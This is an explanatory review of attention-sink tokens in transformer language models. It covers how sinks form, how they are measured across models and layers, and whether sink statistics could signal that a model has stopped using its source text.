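# Attention-sink tokens in transformer language models, and whether attention statistics can signal a loss of grounding

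## What an attention sink is, and what it would mean to signal lost grounding

An attention sink is a token, usually the first in a text, that receives a large share of a language model's attention although it carries little meaning. Sinks appear in nearly all language models built on the transformer, the neural-network design behind today's chatbots. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's Llama 405B on a typical prompt went to the marker that opens the text, which has no content of its own.

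For some years, attention sinks mattered mainly to people who visualized attention or wanted to save memory when running a model. More recently, researchers have become interested in using sinks as a warning that a model is neglecting its source. A model sometimes answers from what it learned in training instead of the passage, image or recording that came with the question, and some researchers suspect that attention shifts to the sink when this happens. This has to be tested by experiment, but much of the difficulty is in stating the claim precisely, because "attention to the sink" and "neglect of the source" can each mean more than one thing.

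### How a head distributes its attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, or special markers such as the one for the start of a text. It represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, and revises these vectors layer by layer. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of OpenAI's early model GPT-2 small, describes how each layer adds the outputs of its attention heads and a small feed-forward network to the existing vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because these outputs are added, a head whose output is close to zero leaves the token's vector nearly unchanged.

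Attention heads carry information from one token to another, whereas the feed-forward network handles each token on its own. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so 144 heads in all, each with its own pattern of attention. For every token a head computes three vectors. The query represents what the token is looking for, the key represents what the token offers to others, and the value is the content that it passes on if another token attends to it. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, combines them in a formula that one can write out for token i as follows:

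s(i, j) = q(i) · k(j) / √d

A(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / (exp(s(i, 1)) + exp(s(i, 2)) + … + exp(s(i, i)))

output(i) = A(i, 1) v(1) + A(i, 2) v(2) + … + A(i, i) v(i)

The first line computes a score for how well the query of token i matches the key of token j, where d is the number of entries in the key vector. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights. The third multiplies each value by its weight and adds the results. The sums stop at i because text-generating models use a causal mask, which prevents a token from attending to later tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its one weight is always 1.

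Each token's weights must sum to 1, because the denominator in the second line is the total of all the numerators. An exponential is never zero, so no visible token gets a weight of exactly zero. A head therefore has no direct way of adding nothing. If the query of the fourth token in a text matches nothing in particular, so that all four scores are equal, each weight is 0.25, and the head adds the average of the four values to the token whether or not that average is useful. If the first token's key instead scores 1.95 higher than the rest, the weights become 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, because exp(1.95) is about 7. If the first token also has a small value norm, meaning that its value vector is short, most of the attention goes to a token that contributes almost nothing, and the head adds little. Softmax makes this arrangement convenient, but training experiments are needed to test whether it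 explains why sinks form.

### From "null attention" to attention sinks

Researchers first reported attention sinks while looking for grammatical structure in attention patterns. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) ran Wikipedia sentences through GPT-2 small and found that on average 57% of the attention went to the first token, and in some heads over 97%. Tokens seemed to attend to the first position by default when nothing elsewhere was relevant to a head. Vig and Belinkov called this "null attention" and excluded it from their statistics as uninformative. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reported similar results for the larger GPT-2 Medium, where the first token received 52% of all attention and was the most attended token in 76% of pairs of a head and an attending token.

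BERT, a Google model that reads text in both directions, has no causal mask, and its main sink was the separator, a token that marks the end of each passage. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator, compared with about 1/64 if attention were spread evenly. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) likewise found that the separator received the most attention in the last layer on most of the tasks it tested, while punctuation received the most on the others.

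Clark and colleagues considered two explanations. The first was that the separator might collect a summary of the passage for other heads to read. In that case the separator should attend widely over the passage, but more than 90% of its attention went to separators. The second was that heads attend to the separator when their function does not apply. In one head that linked direct objects to their verbs, for instance, words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator. Clark and colleagues also measured gradients, which estimate how much a small change in an attention weight would alter BERT's output. From layer 5 on, the gradients for attention to the separator were very small. They therefore described this attention as a "no-op", the programmer's word for an instruction that does nothing. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) still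 lists two readings of the sink, a null position and a staging area where the model stores information for later, and notes that both predict the same measurable pattern.

The term "attention sink" came from an engineering problem. When a model generates text, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, and in a long conversation the cache outgrows the available memory. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) showed that saving memory by keeping only the most recent tokens fails badly once the first tokens drop out of the cache.

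Their clearest experiment ran Llama-2-13B on a 65,000-token book and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. Perplexity was 5,158 with the latest 1,024 tokens in the cache, but 5.40 with the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020. When Xiao and colleagues replaced those first four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was only 5.60, so performance depended on having tokens in those positions and hardly at all on their content. The damage from dropping the first tokens varied between models. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90, while the Llama-2 models failed almost completely. On a stream of easy science questions, Llama-2-70B-Chat answered 91% correctly when given each question separately, 0.12% when the cache held only recent tokens, and 91% when the cache also kept the first four.

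Xiao and colleagues named these tokens "attention sinks" and traced the collapse to the softmax. The first token supplies a large part of the denominator, so removing it increases every other weight. In the example above, the weights go from 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to three weights of one third, and the head adds more than three times as much of each remaining value as before. The collapse is compatible with the small gradients in BERT because slightly changing the attention on a sink may have little effect, even though deleting the sink moves all of its attention onto tokens that do have content.

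The collapse shows that these models, once trained, depend on being able to attend to a sink. Xiao and colleagues did not compare the amount of attention on the sink in good and bad answers, so their experiment does not show whether that amount rises when an answer goes wrong.

### Sink score and sink rate

A picture of an attention pattern is enough to notice a sink, but with hundreds of heads one needs a number. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, defined two. Write A(i, k) for the weight that token i gives to token k in one head, and T for the number of tokens in the text. Then

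sink score of token k = (A(k, k) + A(k+1, k) + … + A(T, k)) / (T − k + 1)

This is the average weight that token k receives from itself and from every later token. The denominator counts the tokens that are able to attend to it. For a model with L layers of H heads,

sink rate = (number of heads in which the first token's sink score exceeds ε) / (L × H)

with the threshold ε usually at 0.3. A small example shows how the score behaves. Each row below holds the weights of one attending token, and the last row gives the resulting sink scores.

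| Attending token | To token 1 | To token 2 | To token 3 | To token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | | |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.15 | |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Sink score** | 0.85 | 0.083 | 0.125 | 0.10 |

The first token scores (1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7) / 4 = 0.85. Tokens 2 and 3 each receive 0.25 in total, but three tokens can attend to token 2 and only two to token 3, so their scores are 0.083 and 0.125. Token 4's score is just its weight on itself. Scores near the end of a text average very few weights, so they are less informative.

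Text length also affects the first token's score. The first token's weight on itself is always 1, so its score is at least 1/T. A head that spread its attention evenly would still give the first token a score of 0.52 in a text of four tokens, well over the threshold, but only 0.07 in a text of 64. Gu and colleagues therefore advise fixing T, for example at 64, before comparing sink rates. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and not very sensitive to length, but they say there is no principled way to choose the best value.

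*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) credits the sink score to Gu and colleagues but prints the denominator as T − i for token i. This formula works if tokens are numbered from 0. If they are numbered from 1, it gives the first token in the table an impossible average of 1.13 and divides by zero for the last.

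Neither number captures everything that defines a sink. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) require a sink to receive very high attention while carrying very little information, and they stress this mismatch. A sink score measures only the attention, so a name central to a paragraph could score high in some head because it is informative. The score also leaves out the value norm, so two tokens with the same score can differ greatly in what they add to the residual stream.

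### Unsupported, false and badly reasoned answers

"Hallucination" is a looser term than "sink". It commonly means any fluent output that is false or unsupported, which includes at least three kinds of failure. An answer may lack support in the source supplied with the question, contradict real-world facts, or result from a mistake in reasoning.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives the example of a passage that says Google was founded in 2001, when the actual year was 1998. If a user asks for the year according to the passage, "2001" is a grounded answer even though it is factually wrong, while "1998" is ungrounded because it comes from the model's training rather than the passage. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, makes the same distinction. A model whose training data end before the latest Olympic Games will name the previous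 host city when asked for the most recent one. *HalluLens* does not count this outdated answer as a hallucination, because it agrees with the model's training data.

Reasoning errors are also different, because a model can make them while using its input. Asked how many pencils there are in three boxes of twelve, a model may take both numbers correctly from the question but miscalculate and answer 34. *HAD* (2025), which divides hallucinations into eleven kinds, likewise separates flawed reasoning from conflict with the input and classifies it as inconsistency within the output.

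The standard terms for hallucination are not much help here because papers define them differently. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) called a hallucination "intrinsic" when a summary misrepresents material in the document and "extrinsic" when it adds material from outside. Bang and colleagues keep both words but use "extrinsic" for a conflict with the training data. The same true but unsupported detail in a summary can therefore be extrinsic in one paper and intrinsic in another. It is safer to check what counted as a bad answer in each study.

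In ordinary data, lost grounding and falsehood tend to occur together, which makes them easy to confuse. Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. The best system, BERTS2S, put unsupported content into 73.1% of its summaries. Only 7.8% of its summaries were unsupported but judged true by all three annotators, or about one in nine of the unsupported ones. On data like these, a detector of either failure would look like a fairly good detector of the other.

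A source can also support an answer that doesn't depend on it. If the passage gives the correct year, 1998, a model may answer "1998" without having used the passage, and an annotator will still mark the answer as supported. Grounding here means that the answer depends on the source and would have been different if the source had been different. Checking an answer against its source establishes only support. Testing for dependence requires changing or removing the source, or at least choosing one that contradicts the answer the model would give without it.

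### Probes and AUROC

Most of the evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal numbers, without changing the model, to predict a label such as "correct" or "wrong". Often it is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and converts the total to a probability. Clark and colleagues built an early probe on attention. It used BERT's attention weights and standard word vectors to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically, and it was right for 77% of words. Such a result shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it or which of several correlated features the probe picked up.

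The usual measure of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the probability that an error receives a higher risk score than a non-error. Suppose a detector scores three wrong answers at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two right answers at 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

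What an AUROC measures depends on how the answers were labeled. In RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied texts, annotators mark whatever the text does not support, even if it is true, so an AUROC on those labels measures how well a score predicts unsupported content. Binkowski and colleagues label answers by comparing them with a reference answer, and two of their seven datasets consist of mathematics problems. Their AUROC therefore measures how well sink scores predict wrong answers of every kind, including arithmetic mistakes.

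### The hypothesis

The hypothesis is that attention moves to sinks when a model stops using its input. Binkowski and colleagues describe a shift from attention spread over the input to computation dominated by the model's prior knowledge. The softmax makes this somewhat plausible, because weight that goes to the sink is not available for the passage. Hajji and colleagues reason similarly that, in tasks where the answer must come from the source, a model that does not attend back to the source while generating its answer is probably relying on prior knowledge.

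When attention leaves the passage, it can move to the text the model has just written rather than to the sink. *SinkTrack* (2026) reports that as the answer gets longer, attention drifts towards recent tokens and away from the instructions or the image, while the first token keeps a very high share throughout. If this is typical, a model can lose its grounding in the source while the first token's sink score barely changes.

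The sink is also normally part of the prompt, so "attention to the input" is ambiguous. Suppose tokens 1 to 3 in the table are the prompt and token 4 is the answer. The answer gives 0.9 of its attention to the prompt, but 0.7 of that goes to the sink and only 0.2 to tokens with content. If its weights changed to 0.9, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.04, attention to the prompt would rise to 0.96 while attention to the content fell to 0.06. A measure that counts the sink as input would indicate better grounding.

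Any signal would also have to stand out against a high and steady background. The 57% in GPT-2 small came from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, which involved no question or source text. The sink score also averages over the whole text, including the prompt. Agnimo and colleagues report that sources in RAGTruth average 698 tokens and answers 194, so the answer contributes only about a fifth of the weights in the first token's score. Even a marked change during the answer would therefore shift the average only slightly.

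The Google example offers a way to test the hypothesis. With the false passage in the prompt, a detector of wrong answers should rate "2001" as riskier, while a detector of lost grounding should rate "1998" as riskier because the passage doesn't support it, even though it is true. If sink scores track grounding, they should be higher when the model answers "1998".

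## Measurements in trained models: how sinks vary across heads, layers and inputs

A rise in a sink score can count as a sign of lost grounding only if we know how much the score varies for other reasons, such as the subject of the text, its length or the layer. Most systematic measurements come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Measurements on newer models are less complete and do not always agree with the older ones.

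### Natural text, random tokens and repetition

Gu and colleagues gave four models, all from 2024 or earlier, three kinds of input: natural text, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and one random token repeated. These are the resulting sink rates for the first token.

| Model | Natural text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0% | 70.3% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5% | 75.2% | 0% |
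| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5% | 90.1% | 0% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0% | 91.2% | 0% |

The sink does not need meaningful text, but the sink rate fell in all four models when the input was random tokens. Random tokens give a head almost nothing useful to retrieve, so the rate should have risen if heads simply moved to the sink whenever the text was useless to them. LLaMA3-8B's rate was already near its maximum, but GPT2-XL's had plenty of room to rise. Random tokens are unlike anything in the training data, so this is weak evidence about ordinary failures, but it does not support the idea that less usable input leads to a higher sink rate.

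The zeros in the last column follow from algebra. Mistral and Llama models use rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys but not the token vectors, so that a score depends on the distance between two tokens. If a text consists of one token repeated, all its tokens enter the first layer with the same vector and so have the same value vector v. A head's weights sum to 1, so its weighted average of these value vectors is also v. Every token therefore receives the same output, the feed-forward network turns identical vectors into identical vectors, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The first token normally differs from the rest because it develops massive activations, which are extremely large numbers in a few coordinates. When one token is repeated throughout the text, every token develops them, and the attention disperses.

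Gu and colleagues also derived a limit on the attention weights. In a model with no position encoding at all, the t-th token gives exactly 1/t to each token it can see. With rotary encoding, if no score is larger than ξ in size,

weight on any one token ≤ exp(2ξ) / (exp(2ξ) + t − 1)

which goes to zero as t grows. At short lengths the limit is loose. For ξ = 2 and t = 64 it is still 0.46, so for texts of that length it is the measured rate of zero, more than the proof, that shows the sink has gone.

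GPT2-XL keeps its sink on repeated tokens because it adds a learned position vector to each token, so the first copy differs from the second from the start. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first position vector with the fifth, the sink rate on repeated tokens fell from 62.3% to 0.2%. Swapping the two vectors moved the sink to the fifth token, which had a rate of 57.6%, compared with 1.4% for the first. The sink in this model therefore depends on the first position vector and hardly at all on which token it is added to.

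### Chat training, subject matter and length

The further training that turns a base model into a chat model made almost no difference to the sink rate in three of the four pairs that Gu and colleagues compared. LLaMA3-8B had a sink rate of 99.0% as a base model and 98.9% as a chat model, and the rate changed by less than one percentage point in both sizes of LLaMA2. In Mistral-7B, it fell from 97.5% to 88.3%. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the whole distribution of scores over heads in 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 families, all released in 2024. Fine-tuned models were closest to their own base models, with distances near zero.

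Subject matter also has little effect on the overall sink rate. Gu and colleagues tested four models on 100 texts from each of the 17 parts of the Pile, a training dataset that includes code, court opinions, patents, biomedical abstracts and emails. Each model's sink rate was similar across the 17 parts at thresholds of 0.2 and 0.3, with small fluctuations at 0.4.

Text length affects the sink rate more. The rate tends to fall as the text gets longer, and it falls faster under a stricter threshold. Sink rates would therefore differ between short correct answers and long wrong ones even if the heads behaved the same way on both.

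### Larger and newer models

Barbero and colleagues measured attention sinks in the 2024 Llama 3.1 family on 170 prompts. They used a much stricter threshold of 0.8, so their sink rates are not comparable with the 99% above.

| Model | Attention heads | Sink rate at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78.3% |

The last number is probably the basis of Barbero and colleagues' statement about almost 80% of the attention, since their paper refers to this measurement for details. But 78.3% is the share of heads that give the first token more than 0.8 of their attention, which implies only that the token's average share of attention over all heads is at least 0.62.

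*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) comes closest to repeating the older measurements on a 2025 model. It reports sink rates for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B on texts of up to 64 tokens. At the usual threshold of 0.3, the rate was 70.4% excluding the first layer and 84.5% excluding the first eight. Most heads in this model still have sinks, but the share is smaller than in LLaMA3-8B, mostly because the sinks start in later layers.

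The OLMo-2 family departs much further from the pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the first-token score that exactly 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct exceed. It was 0.077 on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects), 0.109 on WinoGrande (a test of what pronouns refer to) and 0.265 on PIQA (a test of everyday physical reasoning). All three scores are below the usual threshold of 0.3, so the model's sink rate at that threshold is at most 15% on each test. A detector based on first-token sinks would therefore have few sinks to measure in this model.

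The three cut-offs also differ a good deal, which seems to contradict the finding that subject matter is unimportant. Prompt length probably explains part of the difference. The PIQA prompts contained no worked examples, while the MMLU and WinoGrande prompts contained five each, and longer prompts lower the first-token score. The heads above the cut-off were also distributed differently, making up more than 60% of layer 23 on MMLU and more than half of layer 3 on PIQA. Length could contribute to this too, because heads in early layers often spread their attention widely, which inflates the first-token score in short texts. Gu and colleagues fixed the length, so theirs is the cleaner test of subject matter, though only for older models.

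### The layer at which sinks begin

Sinks are weak in the earliest layers of most models. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that attention to the first token in Llama-2-7B starts low and jumps around layer 2, the same layer at which that token's vector suddenly becomes very long. They conclude that the onset is a fixed property of a model's depth and architecture.

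Not all newer models fit this pattern. In *Before Attention Sinks Form*, Yang and Song (2026) recorded the onset separately for each prompt in eight models, six of them from 2025 or later. They counted a sink as formed at the first layer where at least half of the heads gave the first token an average attention weight above 0.3. They averaged only over tokens from the seventeenth on, which removes most of the inflation that very early tokens cause. The results below are for 64-token prompts unless the table gives another length, and layers are numbered from 0.

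| Model | Where the sink forms |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Present at the first layer measured |
| Gemma 3 12B | Early, and stronger in later layers |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Near layer 4, with some variation |
| Qwen3-8B | Layer 3 for 10 prompts, layer 7 for 40 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | Between layers 6 and 16 (256 tokens, lasting at least two layers) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Forms, vanishes and returns |

In Qwen3-8B, the variation between prompts mostly disappears in longer texts. At 256 tokens, the sink formed at layer 7 in 499 of 500 prompts. The variation remains in GLM-Z1, a reasoning model from Zhipu. Of 500 prompts of the same length, 260 had a lasting sink from layer 7, and 71 had one only from layer 16. In such a model, a score from layer 10 could differ between two prompts just because the sink had not yet formed in one of them.

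Two of the models have designs that make a single model-wide number hard to interpret. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B alternates between full attention and sliding-window attention, in which a token can see only a limited stretch of recent text. Once the first token is outside that window, its weight in those layers is necessarily zero. Qwen3.6-27B uses full attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the sink varies between those layers. At 256 tokens, 11 of 50 prompts met Yang and Song's criterion at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 again at layer 47 and none at layer 51. Sinks were also much less common in longer inputs. At 64 tokens, 45 of 50 prompts had a sink somewhere in the model, but at 256 tokens only 27 did. It is therefore not safe to assume that current models have the near-constant sink known from Llama.

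Even in models with a lasting sink, its strength varies with depth. Barbero and colleagues found the middle layers of Llama 3.1 much more active than the others, meaning that fewer of their heads attended mostly to the sink. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, found that the sink also weakens in the middle layers of a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model that DeepSeek released in 2025. Other tokens start to act as sinks at about the depth where the first token's sink is weakest.

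### Sinks on full stops, newlines and digits

Su and colleagues list three kinds of token that become sinks in text-generating models: initial tokens, strong delimiters such as full stops, and words with little meaning of their own. For example, *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) tests OLMo-7B on the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." In layer 24, the first token and the full stop together received between 90% and 100% of the attention, averaged over heads.

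Such sinks usually form at the same layer as the first-token sink and last just as long. Wong and colleagues found another type, which they call secondary sinks. They ran long solutions to competition mathematics problems through 11 model families and looked for tokens whose internal vectors came to point in almost the same direction as the first token's. In the DeepSeek model, tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 of one solution looked ordinary up to layer 22 and then became sinks. Secondary sinks receive less attention than the first token and last for 2 to 22 layers. In Qwen3-14B, a 2025 model, newlines and spaces each accounted for about 20% of them, and the digit 1 for 14%.

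The number of these sinks varies greatly between models. In the same 30 solutions, Wong and colleagues found none in Llama-3.1-8B, 134 in Qwen3-8B and 33,727 in Qwen3-32B. They found 32 in Qwen2.5-7B but 95,854 in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a related model trained extensively on mathematics. So further training can change sinks, although ordinary chat training mostly does not.

Later sinks complicate a test of grounding because they can occur anywhere, including in the source passage, where attention to a newline would count as attention to the source. A score based only on the first token would not count them.

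### The apostrophe head

Rates for a whole model give little information about how any one head behaves from token to token. Barbero and colleagues describe an unusually clear case, a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B, a Google model from 2024. They compare this head, which has two modes, to an if-else statement in a program.

When the word "don't" is split into the tokens "don", an apostrophe and "t", the token before "t" is the apostrophe. The query of "t" matches the apostrophe's key strongly, so the softmax gives the apostrophe a weight close to 1, and the head adds the apostrophe's value vector to the representation of "t". This changes the representation substantially, because the apostrophe had the largest value norm among the tokens Barbero and colleagues plotted. The next word has no apostrophe directly before it, so its best match is the marker at the start of the text, which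 takes nearly all the weight. The marker had the smallest value norm of the plotted tokens, so the head adds very little.

The head therefore attends to its sink most of the time because it is specialized for a pattern that seldom occurs. Its sink score barely reflects this specialization. Suppose that a text has 100 tokens, three of them directly after an apostrophe, and that the attention weights are exactly 0 or 1. The first token's score is then 0.97, compared with 1 if the text had no apostrophes, although the head does something completely different at those three tokens. The score would fall below the 0.3 threshold only if more than 70 of the 100 tokens followed an apostrophe.

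### Heads that switch with the type of text

Other heads respond to something broader than a single character, such as the kind of text. Guo and colleagues found that head 25 in layer 16 of Llama 2-7B attended to the first token on Wikipedia articles but attended elsewhere on program code from GitHub. When they set the head's output to zero, the model became considerably worse at predicting the next token on code but only minimally worse on Wikipedia. They call the head dormant on Wikipedia and active on code. They found similar behavior in many more heads, though the conditions for it are harder to describe.

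This is compatible with the flat sink rates across the 17 parts of the Pile. Llama 2-7B has 1,024 heads, so one head that stops attending to the sink on code lowers the rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, and another head that becomes dormant on code offsets that drop.

There is a mathematical reason to expect switching heads to use a sink. *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* (2026) considers a head that must output exactly zero at some tokens and copy an earlier token at others, in a model where the first token's value is zero. The paper proves that such a head must give all its attention to the first token at the zero-output tokens if all the input vectors lie strictly on one side of a plane through the origin, so that no weighted average of them can be zero. The same result holds under a full-rank condition, which also rules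 out cancellation.

Real heads do not meet these conditions exactly. A head's output can be small because several tokens have short value vectors, so an inactive head may have a low first-token score. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested how well different measures identify inactive heads by zeroing the heads each measure selected, separately for each prompt, and measuring accuracy on the MMLU benchmark. With the best of their other measures, usually the size of the head's output, they could remove an average of 12.2% of heads across the 14 models and stay within 1% of the original accuracy. With attention to the first token, they could remove only 4.6%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 11.0% and 1.0%.

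*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed heads one at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and two 2025 models, Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, and found that removing those with high first-token scores had minimal effect on MMLU performance. However, small losses can add up when many heads are removed at once. A head that gives high attention to the first token is likely contributing little, but the size of its output is a better check.

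### Why a grounding signal would have to be in single heads

Suppose neglect of the source pushed some heads toward the sink, say 20 of the 1,024 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and raised their first-token scores from 0.5 to 0.9. The sink rate would not change, because these heads were already above 0.3. The average score over all heads would rise by only 0.008, less than one would expect from a modest difference in length. In the 20 heads themselves, the rise of 0.4 would be easy to see. So if sinks carry information about grounding, it should show up in individual heads, and most clearly in their weights at the answer tokens, because averaging over the whole text would dilute a brief switch, as it does in the apostrophe head.

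Individual heads also respond most strongly to the other influences. A head may attend less to its sink because the text contains code or an apostrophe, and a classifier given a thousand per-head values can learn to recognize the type of question instead of whether the model used the source. Changing only the year in the Google passage would separate the two, because the question, format and length would stay the same.

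## Training and editing experiments on why sinks form

To study why sinks form, researchers have trained sets of models that differ in a single respect, and have edited single components of trained models to see whether the sink remains. These experiments come closer to identifying the cause than measurements of finished models, which cannot do so because any two released models differ in many ways at once. The cause matters for the grounding hypothesis because it determines what a change in a sink score can mean.

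### Small models trained from scratch

Gu and colleagues trained small Llama-style models on 5 billion tokens from the Pile. Each had 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, not counting word embeddings. In the standard version, the first token's sink rate was 18.2%, or about 15 of the 80 heads. The sink appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000 and then strengthened. When they trained on much less data for the same number of steps, no sink formed.

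The training data also determined where the sink formed. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first two tokens of every training text with random ones, the sink moved to the second token, which had a sink rate of 14.1%, compared with 2.0% for the first. When they put the same fixed token in second or third place in every text, the sink formed on that token. Sinks formed under all six position encoding schemes tested, including one with no position encoding.

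In the most informative runs, Gu and colleagues changed the attention computation. In one, they gave each head a key bias, an extra learned key that belongs to no token, and fixed its value vector at zero. A head can then attend to this key without adding anything to its output. In another, they replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which converts each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1, so the weights no longer need to sum to 1. The validation loss in the table measures the error in predicting held-out text, so lower is better.

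| Change to attention | Sink rate, first token | Sink rate, bias | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2% | | 3.73 |
| Key bias with zero value | 0% | 73.3% | 3.72 |
| Value bias only | 17.5% | | 3.73 |
| Sigmoid, not normalized | 0.44% | | 3.70 |
| Sigmoid, normalized | 30.2% | | 3.74 |

The key bias completely replaced the first token as the sink, and many more heads used it than had used the first token. When Gu and colleagues gave the bias a fixed value vector of length 20 instead of a zero vector, its sink rate was only 1.5%, and the first token's rate rose to 25.9%. Training therefore favored a sink that adds little to the head's output.

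In the last row, each sigmoid weight is divided by the total so that the weights sum to 1. The sink came back, which suggests that it depends on this division and not on the exponential function in the softmax. Unnormalized weights don't have a fixed sum, so Gu and colleagues had to divide them by their total before computing a sink rate. The resulting 0.44% means that the first token rarely dominated the others, but it does not measure how often a head was silent, because the division makes a head with tiny weights on every token look the same as one with large weights on every token.

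The effect persisted in models with 1 billion parameters. The sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with the unnormalized sigmoid, though validation loss was slightly worse with the sigmoid (3.10 against 3.07). Li and colleagues also found that sigmoid attention suppressed sinks in a model with 152 million parameters, but that model learned more slowly than the softmax one and ended with a higher loss. Removing the normalization seems to impair training somewhat, at least in some setups. All of these models are much smaller than current ones.

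However, requiring attention weights to sum to 1 does not by itself force a sink to form. Li and colleagues trained another model that kept the softmax, so its weights still summed to 1, but rescaled each head's output to a standard size immediately after the weighted average. This also suppressed the sink, and the average validation loss over four runs fell from 2.781 to 2.742. The sum-to-one rule therefore helps to produce sinks in a standard transformer, but whether they appear depends on other parts of the design.

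### From the first token to a near-constant key

Researchers have traced how the first token becomes a sink in Llama-style models. The process starts with the causal mask, which lets the first token attend only to itself. Its attention output is therefore its own value vector, while each later token's output is an average of several tokens' value vectors. Averaging reduces variance, and Li and colleagues argue that this difference in variance sets the first token apart.

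Researchers edited Llama-2-7B to test why sinks form. When they prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, that token became a new sink. The same edit worked in Llama-3-8B. Amplifying the difference between the token's attention output and the average output also created a sink. Lengthening the output vector by the same factor did not, so greater length alone does not explain the new sink.

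Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that massive activations arise next, in one or two early feed-forward blocks. They remain in the residual stream through most of the network and disappear near the end, when late blocks add opposite values. The block responsible is in the second layer of Llama 2 7B and the seventh layer of Qwen3 8B, in each case one layer before the sink usually begins.

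For Llama 2 7B, Sun and colleagues approximate the block's output in an affected coordinate k as

output(k) ≈ λ(k) (s · h)²

where h is the token's normalized vector, s is a direction that all the affected coordinates share, and λ(k) is a large constant. Because of the square, doubling a token's alignment with s quadruples the output. The first token attends only to itself, so the early attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text, and this transformation turns it toward s. In seven Llama and Qwen models, more than 98% of the vocabulary developed massive activations when placed first. Full stops and newlines can follow the same route because some early heads make them attend mostly to themselves, which imitates the isolation of the first token.

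Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, dispute part of this account. The formula assumes that the block's activation function passes its inputs through almost unchanged, but they found this approximately true in only one of six models, Llama-2-7B. They instead attribute the massive activations to a single input coordinate. If its value x is large enough, the block's output approaches x² times a fixed vector. In Llama-3.2-1B, this coordinate was about 8.8 for the first token, and the resulting activations reached about 400.

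Mao and colleagues then overwrote this coordinate for the first token in ten sentences. The token's sink score in the next layer fell from 0.89 to about 0.46 when the new value was −7.5 or lower, but stayed near 0.89 for values of −2.5 and above. Later tokens in one of their examples had values between about −0.8 and 1.0, so giving the first token an ordinary value was not enough to weaken its sink. Something else about the first token's vector must also contribute to the sink.

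The last step is normalization. Before computing queries, keys and values, a Llama-style layer rescales each token's vector to a standard length, using the formula

normalized h = √d × h / ‖h‖

where d is here the number of coordinates in h, and ‖h‖ is its length. Take two tokens with four coordinates each, (1000, 1, −2, 3) and (800, −3, 1, 2). After normalization they are roughly (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.006) and (2, −0.008, 0.003, 0.005). Their differences have almost vanished. In Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues found that the first token's largest coordinate after this step was about 260 times the average size of the others.

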